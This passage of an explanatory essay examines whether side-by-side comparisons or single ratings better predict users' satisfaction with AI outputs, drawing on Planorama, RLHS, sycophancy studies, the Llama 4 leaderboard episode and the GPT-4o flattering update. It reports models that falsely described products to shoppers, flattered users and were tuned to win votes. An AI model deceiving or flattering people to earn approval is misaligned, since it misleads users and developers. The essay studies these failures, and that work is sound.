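In 129 of the 300 pairs, most people preferred the less helpful plan. In one of these pairs, the plans were for working out how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game, given that she scored 345 points in 15 games and averaged 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game.

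The plan most people preferred works with totals. It subtracts 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers from the total of 345, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers. Over 15 games, that is 3 per game. The other plan first divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 for free throws and 10 for two-pointers, which leaves 9 points, or 3 three-pointers. Both methods are correct, but only 30% of people who used the first plan got the right answer on their first try, compared with 100% of those who used the second.

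Balepur and colleagues suggest that people preferred the first plan because adding everything up before dividing is more familiar. That method also involves larger numbers. Both plans require converting points to baskets, which is easy to forget. Even the paper's summary of the first plan omits this step and gives the result of the subtraction as 45.

Other failures were even harder to foresee. One trivia plan used a single search to find the country where a certain team's sport originated, and when one person tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The rejected plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who used it succeeded. In 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, the researchers found that most of the steps were correct but that people or the AI agent had carried them out badly.

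### Comparison or ignorance?

Planorama shows that a comparison can fail to predict which output will be more useful, but it doesn't establish distinction bias. Balepur and colleagues measured success rather than satisfaction, and someone could enjoy following a clear, familiar plan and still get the answer wrong. People also said which plan they expected to be better but not by how much, so we can't tell whether they overestimated the difference.

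A bigger problem is that nobody was shown just one plan and asked to predict how well they would do with it. The people who chose the wrong basketball plan may have been misled by comparing the two plans, or they may just not have known how the calculation would go. The failed web search looks like a clear case of not knowing, since nobody could have foreseen it from reading either plan.

One case fits distinction bias better. A neatly structured maths plan led to the wrong answer, while the other plan was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. Everyone picked the neat plan. An unnecessary step stands out next to a plan without one, but it makes almost no difference to someone following the plan. Even here, people must also have missed the error in the neat plan, and they might have missed it without a comparison.

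About a third of the participants didn't compare the plans before using one, although they could switch to the other plan. Their accuracy and speed were similar to everyone else's, so comparing the plans didn't noticeably change how people performed afterwards. But this group made no predictions, so its results can't show why other participants' predictions were inaccurate.

### A test with three groups

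Researchers could separate the two causes with three groups, using the kind of control Hsee and Zhang introduced in their word-list experiment. The first group would see two outputs together and predict how satisfied a person would be with each one alone. The second would see only one output and make the same prediction about it. The third would use one output for a real task and report how satisfied they were.

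The error in the first group's prediction then splits into two parts:

*E* = (joint gap − single gap) + (single gap − real gap).

The joint gap is the difference in satisfaction that the first group predicts between the two outputs. The single gap is the difference between the predictions of people in the second group who saw one output and those who saw the other. The real gap is the difference in satisfaction that the third group reports. The first part of the sum is the effect of comparing, and the second is the error people make even without comparing. These invented results show how the explanations differ.

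| | Joint gap | Single gap | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison exaggerates the difference | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People don't know how the outputs will work out | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Comparison reveals a real difference | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Researchers need the second group to tell the first two rows apart, and the third group to tell the first row from the last. No study that only compares single ratings with pairwise choices can make the second distinction.

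A small single gap doesn't always mean that people predicted well. People who have no idea how a plan will work out may give every plan a 6, and they will look accurate if the plans turn out to be equally good. The test should therefore include some pairs that are known to differ greatly in use, like the two basketball plans. If people who see one plan at a time miss those differences too, they are less sensitive to differences, not better at forecasting. Hsee and Zhang's control group passed such a test, because its members expected negative words to feel much worse than positive ones.

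People might also spread out their ratings just because they can see two outputs. To check for this, researchers could ask both groups of forecasters how many people out of 100 would solve the problem with each plan, and pay them for accuracy. A number of people has a fixed meaning, unlike a happiness rating of 7. But this forecast measures success rather than satisfaction, so researchers would still need the ratings.

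If satisfaction ratings typically vary by 2 points from person to person, the experiment would need at least 250 users for each output to detect an error of half a point. A company with millions of users could easily run an experiment of that size.

### Memory aids for vocabulary

In the closest study to this design, *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2024), 45 students studied difficult English vocabulary with a flashcard app for three months. A language model had written two memory aids for each word. An aid for "benevolent" might say that the word sounds like "benefit" and that a boss who gives employees benefits is kind.

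Students who got a word wrong saw one of the two aids, rated it from 1 to 5, and kept studying until they got the word right. Students who got a word right saw both aids and picked the one they thought would help them learn better. The app also measured actual learning by recording how many attempts students needed with each aid. The researchers left out ties and checked how often each pair of measures (choices, ratings and attempts) favoured the same aid.

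| Measures compared | Agreement | Pairs of aids |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices and single ratings | 67.5% | 80 |
| Single ratings and learning | 50.7% | 73 |
| Pairwise choices and learning | 40.7% | 59 |

With so few pairs, the 10-point difference between the last two rows could easily be chance, and so could the last row's shortfall from 50%, so the table doesn't show that comparison made the students' judgments worse. The table does suggest that single ratings didn't predict learning either. A student's rating of an aid also had almost no correlation with how many attempts that student then needed (−0.06).

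This suggests that the students didn't know which aids would help. Even those who rated an aid in separate evaluation couldn't tell whether it would work. The two kinds of judgment also agreed with each other more than either agreed with how much students learned, so students seem to have shared a mistaken idea of what a good memory aid looks like.

The measure of learning was very noisy, however, because the researchers had, on average, fewer than four judgments or results per pair. The students who compared the aids had also just got the word right, while those who rated one had just got it wrong. Someone who knows a word may look for different things in a memory aid than someone who doesn't, so the students differed in more than how they judged the aids.

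### When the customer finds out later

Missing information can also make training go wrong, even without distinction bias. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise shoppers, who were played by a larger model. The larger model asked for advice, decided what to buy, and compared two such consultations. In one version it compared them straight after the advice, and in the other it first learned something about how the purchase had turned out.

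The researchers scored the purchases separately. A shopper who bought a product without the required feature got −1, one who bought nothing got 0, and one who bought a suitable product got up to 1, depending on the price. Training the models on immediate judgments raised satisfaction ratings, but purchase scores fell below zero. In one example, a shopper wanted an 8K television, and the model's response falsely described two of the options as 8K. Training on judgments made after the outcome improved both satisfaction and purchase scores.

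The simulated shopper compared two consultations in both versions, so comparison can't explain why only one version went wrong. The result depended on whether the shopper knew the outcome when judging. A real customer could make the same error. If the salesman lies about a television's resolution, the customer will be happy until it arrives, no matter how many televisions they compared in the shop.

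A judge may also lack information that the user has from the start. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes experiments in which a model revised unsatisfactory answers with and without the user's complaint to guide it. Revisions made without the complaint fixed the user's problem less often, but in most settings an AI judge that compared the two versions preferred the one made without it. Those revisions may have been better in other ways, but a judge who doesn't share the user's problem can easily undervalue a solution to it.

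### Faster programmers who liked the assistant less

Even after people have used something, their satisfaction with it can differ from how well they did with it. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers solve short coding problems for 35 minutes. Each worked with one AI assistant or none. Some assistants suggested code as the programmer typed, and others answered questions in a chat window.

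Programmers with the larger of two versions of Meta's CodeLlama spent about 64 seconds less on each task than programmers with no assistant, who averaged 400 seconds, while those with the smaller version spent about 10 seconds more. Among those who used the chat window, the larger version made people 23% faster than the smaller one, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 39%. But programmers accepted 5% of the larger version's typed suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller version's. They also rated the larger version less helpful afterwards, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2 for the smaller one.

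The difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but the assistant that seems to have saved people more time was no more popular. Programmers complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code, and it took about 10 seconds to respond in the chat window, twice as long as the others.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences are a poor guide to their productivity. That isn't distinction bias, because each programmer used and rated only one assistant, in separate evaluation. The rating is therefore a fairly direct measure of experienced satisfaction. If satisfaction is the standard, waiting 10 seconds for an answer is a real drawback, and the low ratings weren't mistaken.

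For the same reason, Planorama doesn't show whether people were wrong about which plan they would be happier with. Its participants might have rated their preferred plans higher afterwards, even though they did no better with them.

### Weeks with the same chatbot

Some recent experiments measure how people feel about an AI system as they use it. Of these, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing people's side-by-side judgments against their experience in use. The researchers gave GPT-4o different instructions to create a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed whatever users thought, a neutral one, and a challenging one that questioned them.

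In one experiment, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with each of three chatbots, one of them sycophantic, and picked the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. In another experiment, 1,364 people either had no chatbot or talked to one of the three four times a week for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with either of the other chatbots.

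The sycophantic style, which people preferred when comparing chatbots, also gave them more satisfying conversations when it was the only one they had. This is evidence against the idea that comparison generally misleads people about AI systems. Hsee and Zhang's theory would also predict this result if people can recognise feeling understood without a second example, as they can with having an interesting job. The experiments can't show whether people exaggerated how much they would prefer the sycophantic style, because the share of people who choose a chatbot can't be compared directly with a rating.

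People may still be worse off with the chatbot they like. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). A developer who made a model more sycophantic could harm users even after correctly predicting that they would enjoy talking to it.

Enjoyment can also fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a model that were more or less eager to form a relationship with them. People talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions were rated 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session,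 the gap was 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness differed little throughout.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers use for training overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run. That seems right, but nobody in the study compared two versions, and a gap that starts large and then shrinks is a sign of adaptation, not distinction bias. A developer who replaced pairwise labels with single ratings of a first conversation would still overestimate how much people will like the behaviour in the long run.

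Wanting to keep using a chatbot isn't a reliable measure of satisfaction either. In the same experiment, people who used the relationship-seeking versions became more interested in AI companionship even as their enjoyment declined. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. If using a product changes what people want, a later preference for it doesn't prove that the first choice was good.

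### A model that won votes

In April 2025, a public leaderboard provided an example of what happens when a developer tunes a model to win comparisons. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of visitors who see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised the model's high score on this leaderboard. Willison noted at the time in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

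But the model in second place wasn't the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head votes and changed its rules. According to The Decoder (2025), the released model ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later.

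The drop of 30 places is less dramatic than it sounds, because neighbouring models often had almost the same score. LMArena uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a model with a 50-point lead over another should win only about 57% of the votes between them. A modest change in how often people prefer a model's answers can move it past many others.

Part of the experimental version's success came from presentation. LMArena's "style control" setting is meant to remove the influence of features such as length and formatting. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version dropped from second to fifth place with this setting on. It should have fallen much further if length and formatting explained all of its success. It may also have had a more appealing tone, which the setting doesn't measure, or answers that were better in substance.

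The released model was capable for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, on an index that combines many tests of ability. That a capable model can win few votes while a related model from the same company wins many is good evidence that tuning for votes works. This also fits the mathematics of reward models, because training with them rewards small but consistent advantages.

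The episode doesn't show that voters were fooled, though people often treat it as proof that they were. Both rankings come from side-by-side votes, so the gap between them is a difference between two models, not between votes and satisfaction. Nobody checked how much the voters would have liked either version after a week. Perhaps the experimental version's long, well-formatted answers would have become tiresome, like the louder recording that wins a comparison and then gets turned down. Or people might have kept liking them, as Ibrahim and colleagues' participants kept liking the sycophantic chatbot.

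*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, proposes tracking the same users over time to see whether their satisfaction rises with models' Arena scores. That would be useful, but users' expectations may rise too, and people who are unhappy with a model may leave. It would be more informative to give each person one of two versions at random, without telling them about the other, and ask how satisfied they are after a day and again after a month. For Llama 4, Meta had both versions and could have run this experiment before choosing which to release.

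## Which judgments to collect, and when comparison is the better guide

Developers can use an experiment like that to choose between two finished models, but training requires judgments of many thousands of answers, and they have to decide what kind to collect. Hsee and Zhang advise shoppers to judge an option in the mode in which they will experience it, and the same rule applies here.

### Three ways to audition loudspeakers

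Hsee and Zhang imagine three ways the salesperson could have run the loudspeaker audition. In the first, the two pairs stand side by side, the buyer switches between them with a remote control, and the salesperson asks which he enjoys more. In the second, the speakers stay side by side, but the buyer concentrates on one pair and writes down his overall impression of it, then does the same for the other. In the third, the pairs are in separate rooms, and the buyer listens to one, writes down his impression, has a cup of tea elsewhere, and then listens to the other.

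They expect the first audition to produce the worst choices and the third to produce the best, but they didn't test this. Even the third isn't pure separate evaluation, because the buyer will still remember the first pair after his tea. He also judges which pair he enjoys more in the first audition, but how much he enjoys each in the other two. If the third worked best, the reason might be the question and not the rooms. And none of the auditions puts the speakers next to his furniture, where the problem arose. Lending him one pair for a week would come closer to how he was going to use them.

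Hsee and Zhang make two exceptions to their advice against direct comparison. The first is for things that people will experience in comparison with others. A woman buying a party dress should compare dresses in the shop, because the guests will compare them at the party. The second is for choices that aim at something besides enjoyment. Hsee and Zhang think a college admissions officer who wants the students with the most academic potential should compare all the applicants, because comparison is more likely to identify those students. That seems plausible, but comparison mainly gives more weight to qualities that are hard to judge in isolation, which helps only if those qualities matter.

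### When a second answer helps

People use most AI answers without seeing an alternative, but some outputs, like the party dress, will be judged against others. A recruiter will read a cover letter alongside other applicants' letters, so the person who asks a chatbot to write one should want a letter that wins comparisons. The same goes for an advertising slogan.

The admissions exception matters more. Someone who asks a chatbot for the right dose of a medicine needs a correct answer, whether or not they enjoy it. They may be content with a fluent but false answer, though a second answer could reveal the error, as with the conflicting dates for a battle. People who evaluate such answers separately are insensitive to the difference between true and false ones, and training a model to satisfy them would not fix that.

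A second answer helps the judge more often when it doesn't repeat the first answer's errors. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose in 20% of its answers. If the errors occur independently, 32% of pairs contain exactly one wrong answer, and the judge can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong. If the model makes the same mistake every time it answers a particular question, the two answers agree and the comparison is falsely reassuring. A judge who notices a disagreement still has to find out which answer is right, and comparison doesn't guarantee that. In the experiments by Jeong and colleagues, comparison made AI judges worse at rejecting attractive answers that ignored the instructions.

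Someone who measures an answer's value by how satisfied its users are will say that if users are equally happy with either of two answers, the difference judges see between them has no value to anyone. Someone who trusts comparison will reply that users with only one answer often don't know what they are missing, and that a developer should care about what is good for users as well as what pleases them.

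Part of this disagreement disappears if we also count how satisfied people are later. A person who takes the wrong dose may well find out, and their satisfaction will then drop even if they never compare doses. But some people never find out, for example because nobody attacks their insecure code, and experienced satisfaction is a poor standard for these cases.

It is a much better standard for style, which Lambert says preference training mostly changes. In one of his examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. A warm one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run and one or two points for people to remember. A user can recognise warmth or bluntness without seeing both replies, so comparison may not exaggerate that difference much. But comparison could easily exaggerate the difference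 between a warm reply and a slightly warmer one, or between four headings and six.

Many answers contain both facts and style, so a developer could collect judgments in two steps. First, some judges would compare answers and look up the facts to list each answer's errors. Then other judges would each see one answer with its list of errors and rate how satisfied they would be with it. The second group would know about the errors without seeing a more attractive alternative.

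### Rating one answer at a time

The most direct way to follow Hsee and Zhang's rule is to show each judge a single answer and ask for a score. A reward model can learn to predict these scores by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the judges' scores. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this method doesn't turn agreement among judges into a large difference in reward.

Suppose, to invent an example, that tidy formatting adds 0.2 points to every judge's rating, and that judges who notice a factual error take off 3 points. If only 10% of judges notice the error, it lowers the wrong answer's average rating by 0.3 points, so a plain correct answer still scores higher than a tidy wrong one. If the same judges compared the two answers and still only 10% noticed the error, the other 90% would pick the wrong answer. The correct answer wins a comparison only if more than half the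 judges notice the error, but it gets the higher average rating if more than about 7% do. Comparison is therefore better here only if it makes errors much easier to spot.

The example favors ratings because it ignores noise. If people's ratings of the same answer typically vary by 1 point, it takes about 800 ratings of each answer to distinguish an average difference of 0.1 from chance. A reward model can pool ratings of similar answers, but it still needs many of them. People also use scales differently, so the worse of two answers may get the higher score if a more lenient judge rates it.

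An advantage of ratings is that they have a fixed meaning. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model to predict helpfulness from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). Their best model, which they also trained on comparisons, gave rewards ranging from −33.50 to 2.654 on a standard test, and those rewards were meaningful only relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. A developer could use the first model to discard every answer that scores below 3, but could use the second only to pick the best of several answers, without learning whether that answer is any good.

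### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot users already rate single answers when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most feedback in practice takes this form. Direct preference optimization needs pairs of answers, so it can't use these labels. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can.

KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. For each answer, KTO first calculates

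*r* = ln(current probability of the answer / its probability before training).

It then compares *r* with a reference point *z*, which is roughly the average of *r* over the answers that the model now gives. If a user approved of the answer, its value is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r* − *z*))),

and if a user disapproved, *r* and *z* change places. Training tries to raise these values, which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely. A larger β makes the curve flatten sooner.

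This curve is steep at the reference point and flat far from it. Its resemblance to the curve for separate evaluation is superficial, because *r* measures how far training has changed the model, not how good the answer is. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a formula for gambling with money almost certainly doesn't describe how people judge text. Examples on the flat parts of the curve have little influence on KTO training. When β(*r* − *z*) is 4 or −4, an example has only about 7% of the influence it would have at the reference point. That is useful if someone mislabeled the example, but harmful if the example is difficult and important.

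KTO did at least as well as direct preference optimization on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one case, switching to KTO raised a model's score on a school mathematics test from 40.0% to 53.5%. In another, KTO used 72% less data, with only one answer to each prompt, and still won 63% of comparisons against reference answers, compared with 60% for direct preference optimization. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the difference may be chance.

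These experiments don't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are better than comparisons, because they didn't use any such ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues took existing sets of preferences and marked every winner as desirable and every loser as undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one was therefore marked undesirable. Since the labels still came from joint evaluation, the experiments tested the training formula rather than the kind of judgment collected.

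*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a passage in stages instead of writing it word by word, as most models do. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO for computer code, using feedback from running the code. A label that comes from running a program doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, so it can't contain distinction bias, but this kind of test doesn't work for writing such as a condolence letter.

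Thumbs ratings are easy to collect, but each one contains little information. A user can give the same thumbs-up to a mildly amusing joke and to advice that saves their life, so thumbs share the main weakness of pairwise labels, which don't record how much a difference matters. The people who press the button may also differ from those who don't.

Developers also have to decide how much to weight approval against disapproval. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually got the best results when the total weight of the approved answers was 1 to 1.5 times that of the disapproved ones. With ten disapproved answers for every approved one, each approval would count 10 to 15 times as much as each disapproval. They suggest giving disapproval more weight where avoiding harm matters most, such as when the goal is to prevent toxic answers.

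### A flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become absurdly flattering, and the company withdrew the update within a week. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *expanding on sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this reward useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But it believed the update's changes, taken together, had weakened its main reward signal.

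Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are usually looking at one answer, so the episode suggests that approval in separate evaluation can mislead developers too. Someone who shows a chatbot a bad business plan may be delighted to hear that it is brilliant. They can enjoy the praise without seeing a more critical answer, and they won't learn that it was undeserved until the business fails.

It isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

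Comparison did not prevent the launch either. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tries it on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they use it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, good results from such tests persuaded the company to go ahead, although some of its testers felt that the model was slightly "off". The testers were told to look at tone and style but had no explicit instructions about sycophancy.

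Unlike someone judging a single answer, the users who complained after the launch remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, so they may have noticed the flattery by comparison. Or they may have enjoyed the first compliment and tired of them by the tenth, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer wouldn't record. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with behaviour that people tire of, but in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks still preferred it, so measuring satisfaction over time won't catch every kind of flattery.

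### Waiting for the outcome

Developers can also change when people judge. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. An AI adviser can therefore earn a higher rating by making people too optimistic. The hindsight method that Liang and colleagues tested on simulated shoppers is meant to remove this incentive. After the shopper decides, a language model simulates what happens next, and the judge sees the outcome before rating the advice. The simulation may be wrong, but it doesn't rely on the adviser's claims, so the adviser can't bias it in its own favour.

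Liang and colleagues also tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking a chatbot. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate judgments, and half used one trained on hindsight judgments. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

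| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Nobody used both chatbots, so all these ratings come from separate evaluation. The first ratings showed no difference between the two chatbots, while the second differed by more than five standard errors. Having people judge an option the same way they will use it isn't enough if they judge before they know what they got.

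The method doesn't require single ratings, either, since the simulated shoppers compared consultations during training. Developers can therefore decide when to collect judgments separately from whether to collect them as single ratings or comparisons.

The experiment was easy in one respect, because the outcome was whether a product had a certain feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer, more complicated chains of consequences. It's hard to imagine a reliable simulation of what happens to someone who follows a chatbot's advice to change careers. Waiting for real outcomes would avoid that problem but could take years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model. The participants also weren't spending their own money on televisions they wanted, so their regret was probably milder than a real customer's.

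### Combining ratings and comparisons

Ratings show roughly how good an answer is, and comparisons can reveal finer differences, so it makes sense to try collecting both. Wang and colleagues, mostly at the chip company Nvidia, collected both for pairs of answers to the same prompt. Judges rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers but couldn't call a tie.

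The table shows how often each reward model scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a test made up of answer pairs.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

In the weighted versions, a "much better" judgment counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. A further adjustment to the last model raised its score to 94.1%, the highest on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

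Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons doesn't matter much, as long as training uses how strong the preferences are. Label quality seems to matter more. They report that models trained on three older sets of labels scored no more than 60% on the test's difficult conversations, while a similar model trained on their own earlier ratings scored above 80%.

These results can't show whether separate evaluation would have been better, because the judges could see both answers while rating them. The test also consists of choices between two answers, so it favours whatever helps a model win comparisons.

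Wang and colleagues also argue that comparison separates answers more finely than ratings do. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still had what they call a consistent winner. But chance alone could produce a figure that high because of how they combined votes. Between three and five judges compared each pair, and the researchers kept the three most similar verdicts. If the judges saw no real difference and marked one answer at random as slightly better, at least three out of five would always agree, so every pair with five judges would have a winner. Pairs with four judges would have a winner 62.5% of the time, and pairs with three judges 25% of the time.

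To get clean labels, the researchers removed 10% of pairs because the judges disagreed too much, and another 22% of the samples because the verdicts averaged about zero. Agreement between judges rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement. Like dropping ties, excluding these pairs can make a trivial difference look important.

For the next version of the project, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected only comparisons, 40,476 in total, from more than 6,400 people, including specialists in science and programming. They encouraged the judges to check facts on the internet, which should make comparison better at exposing errors. They also declared RewardBench obsolete, because the best models scored above 95% and the right choice in some pairs could be guessed from details such as how a mathematical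 answer was formatted. The combined method's small lead in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about what works now.

Their data also show that comparison doesn't remove differences in how people use a scale. Verdicts clustered around "better" in the general, scientific and programming tasks, but around no difference in the multilingual tasks. Different companies supplied the judges for the two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its judges to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers more alike. If the company was the reason, a reward model that uses the strength of preferences would learn larger differences from one company's judges than from the other's.

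A related dataset, *HelpSteer3* (2025), contains written comments instead of scores. Judges read two answers one after the other and wrote about how helpful each was, and they could review both before finishing. Other people then edited the answers to fix the problems. Writing a comment takes longer than voting, but it records the reason for a judgment. A developer who reads that an answer was "less detailed" can ask whether a user with only that answer would have wanted more detail.

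### Six ways of asking

The form of the question also affects the judgments. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and published in October 2026) compared six interfaces. The 360 participants tried to get a good summary of a news article or good colours in a photograph. For up to 20 rounds, they judged the system's latest attempts, and the system used their judgments to produce new ones.

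Some participants rated one attempt at a time, and others chose between two. The rest saw several attempts and rated each one, ranked them with or without ties, or placed them on a scale with labels such as "terrible" and "excellent". The labelled scale records both the order of the attempts and the distances between them.

People who rated one attempt at a time needed more rounds than those who chose between two, and they spent longer on each attempt. Ou and colleagues advise designers to avoid single ratings when the same person makes a series of judgments, partly because people's standards can drift. They recommend choices between two options when speed matters most, and the labelled scale when designers can ask only a few questions.

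The evidence for the labelled scale is stronger for photographs than for summaries. With photographs, the system's estimate of how much people valued its attempts was higher for the labelled scale than for pairwise choices or the other rankings. Ou and colleagues claim the same for summaries, but pairwise choices scored higher in their published statistics. They also used different algorithms for ratings and for choices, so the interface may not be the only reason single ratings did badly.

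The paper is also inconsistent about how satisfied people were with the final summary. Satisfaction averaged 64 out of 100 for people who had chosen between two attempts and 57 for people who had rated attempts one at a time, but the paper describes this difference as unreliable in one place and reliable in another. With photographs, there was no reliable difference.

The single ratings in this study weren't really separate evaluation, because by the tenth round a participant had seen nine other versions of the same summary and could hardly judge the next one without thinking of them. The study is therefore a good guide for designing a tool that helps people find their favourite photograph, but it provides little evidence about ratings from people who each see one answer.

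Labelling companies have the same difficulty, because they train their judges and then need each one to judge hundreds of answers. Chatbot companies could get closer to separate evaluation by asking thousands of their own users to rate one answer each, a day after receiving it. By then, the users will have had a chance to use the answer and will probably not have seen any other.
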